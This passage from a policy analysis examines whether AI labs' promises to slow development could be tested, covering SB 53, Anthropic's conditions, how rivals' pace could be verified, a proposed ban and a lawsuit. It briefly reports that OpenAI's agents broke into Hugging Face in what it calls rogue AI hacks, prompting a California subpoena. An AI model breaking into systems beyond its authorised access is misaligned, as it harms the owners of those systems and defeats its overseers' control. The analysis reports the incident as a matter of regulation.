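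Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to choose the more convenient reading, since Nolan describes the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in coding. But OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause and denied lowering any requirement. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that Rob Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't show that OpenAI broke any law.

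SB 53 may be of limited use in this case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the break-in, and that Senator Scott Wiener thought settling for a narrower law than SB 1047 had been a mistake. Under SB 53, a lab must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, does catastrophic damage, or involves certain kinds of deception by the model. But a lab separately violates the law if it fails to follow its published framework, even if no one is hurt. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance around the world, so how far investigators pursue such failures will matter outside the state too.

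### What the labs say they would accept

Around the time Anthropic dropped its pause promise, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement, Semafor reported. This did not commit them to slowing down if regulators got involved. The leaders of the four biggest labs went further in September 2026 by endorsing a slower pace, but the White House accord that followed set no limit on speed.

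Anthropic's written policy sets the most exact conditions, and they are hard to meet. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' caution only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, and the wording doesn't limit this to American companies. One Chinese lab with such a model could release Anthropic from the promise by publishing no safety evidence. A US law that bound every American lab might satisfy a leader who worries mainly about OpenAI or Google, but it would not by itself meet this condition.

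In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a law that would require tests and let the government block dangerous models. Complying with it would not make a developer immune from state law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that developers would also have to publish summaries of their test results. Such a law could delay a dangerous model by months, but it would not limit how fast a lab could move if its models passed.

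### How a lab could tell that its rivals had slowed

A lab can show that a rival has been careless more easily than it can show that the rival has slowed down. OpenAI can check whether a competitor has released a dangerous model without safeguards by opening an account and testing the model, but it would need to see inside the company to know that the competitor had slowed down. Promises that let a lab relax its precautions are therefore easier to trigger than promises that oblige it to wait. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of the situations it has described applies.

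Suppose two labs agree to halve their pace of research, but one cheats by working at full speed while releasing models on the slower schedule. After six months, it has made six months of progress and its rival only three, giving it a hidden lead of three months. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that labs will find it harder to keep to a slower pace when such hidden leads are possible.

Inspectors could watch data centres and check where chips are to help determine whether a lab was using more compute than it had agreed to. They would find it much harder to tell whether the lab's researchers, or its AI agents, had found a way to train better models on the same chips.

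Existing disclosure rules help labs only a little in checking whether their rivals have slowed down. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so competitors can't read them, and they cover risks rather than the pace of development. Anthropic's policy requires that, in some cases, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company examine its risk reports. If every lab opened its training records to reviewers like these, each would have better grounds to believe that the others had slowed down.

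### Proposed bans and binding rules

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason magazine reported. No leading lab is known to have endorsed it. The leaders' statements could still be sincere, because the bill goes much further than slowing development and would not stop Chinese labs.

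In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings about the danger. An order against all five would come close to a general restriction on American labs. The labs' answers in court will be poor evidence of whether they would accept a slowdown, because the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. A lab that wanted to slow down would still have reason to deny that it had broken those laws.

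Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315. That support makes their requests for regulation more believable. But neither law limits how fast a lab can develop its models, so supporting them doesn't show whether the labs would accept a slowdown.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reported in December 2026 that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator were introducing a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development. The bill may soon provide a better test of these promises, since a lab that objects only to slowing down alone would have good reason to support a limit that also applied to the other American labs.
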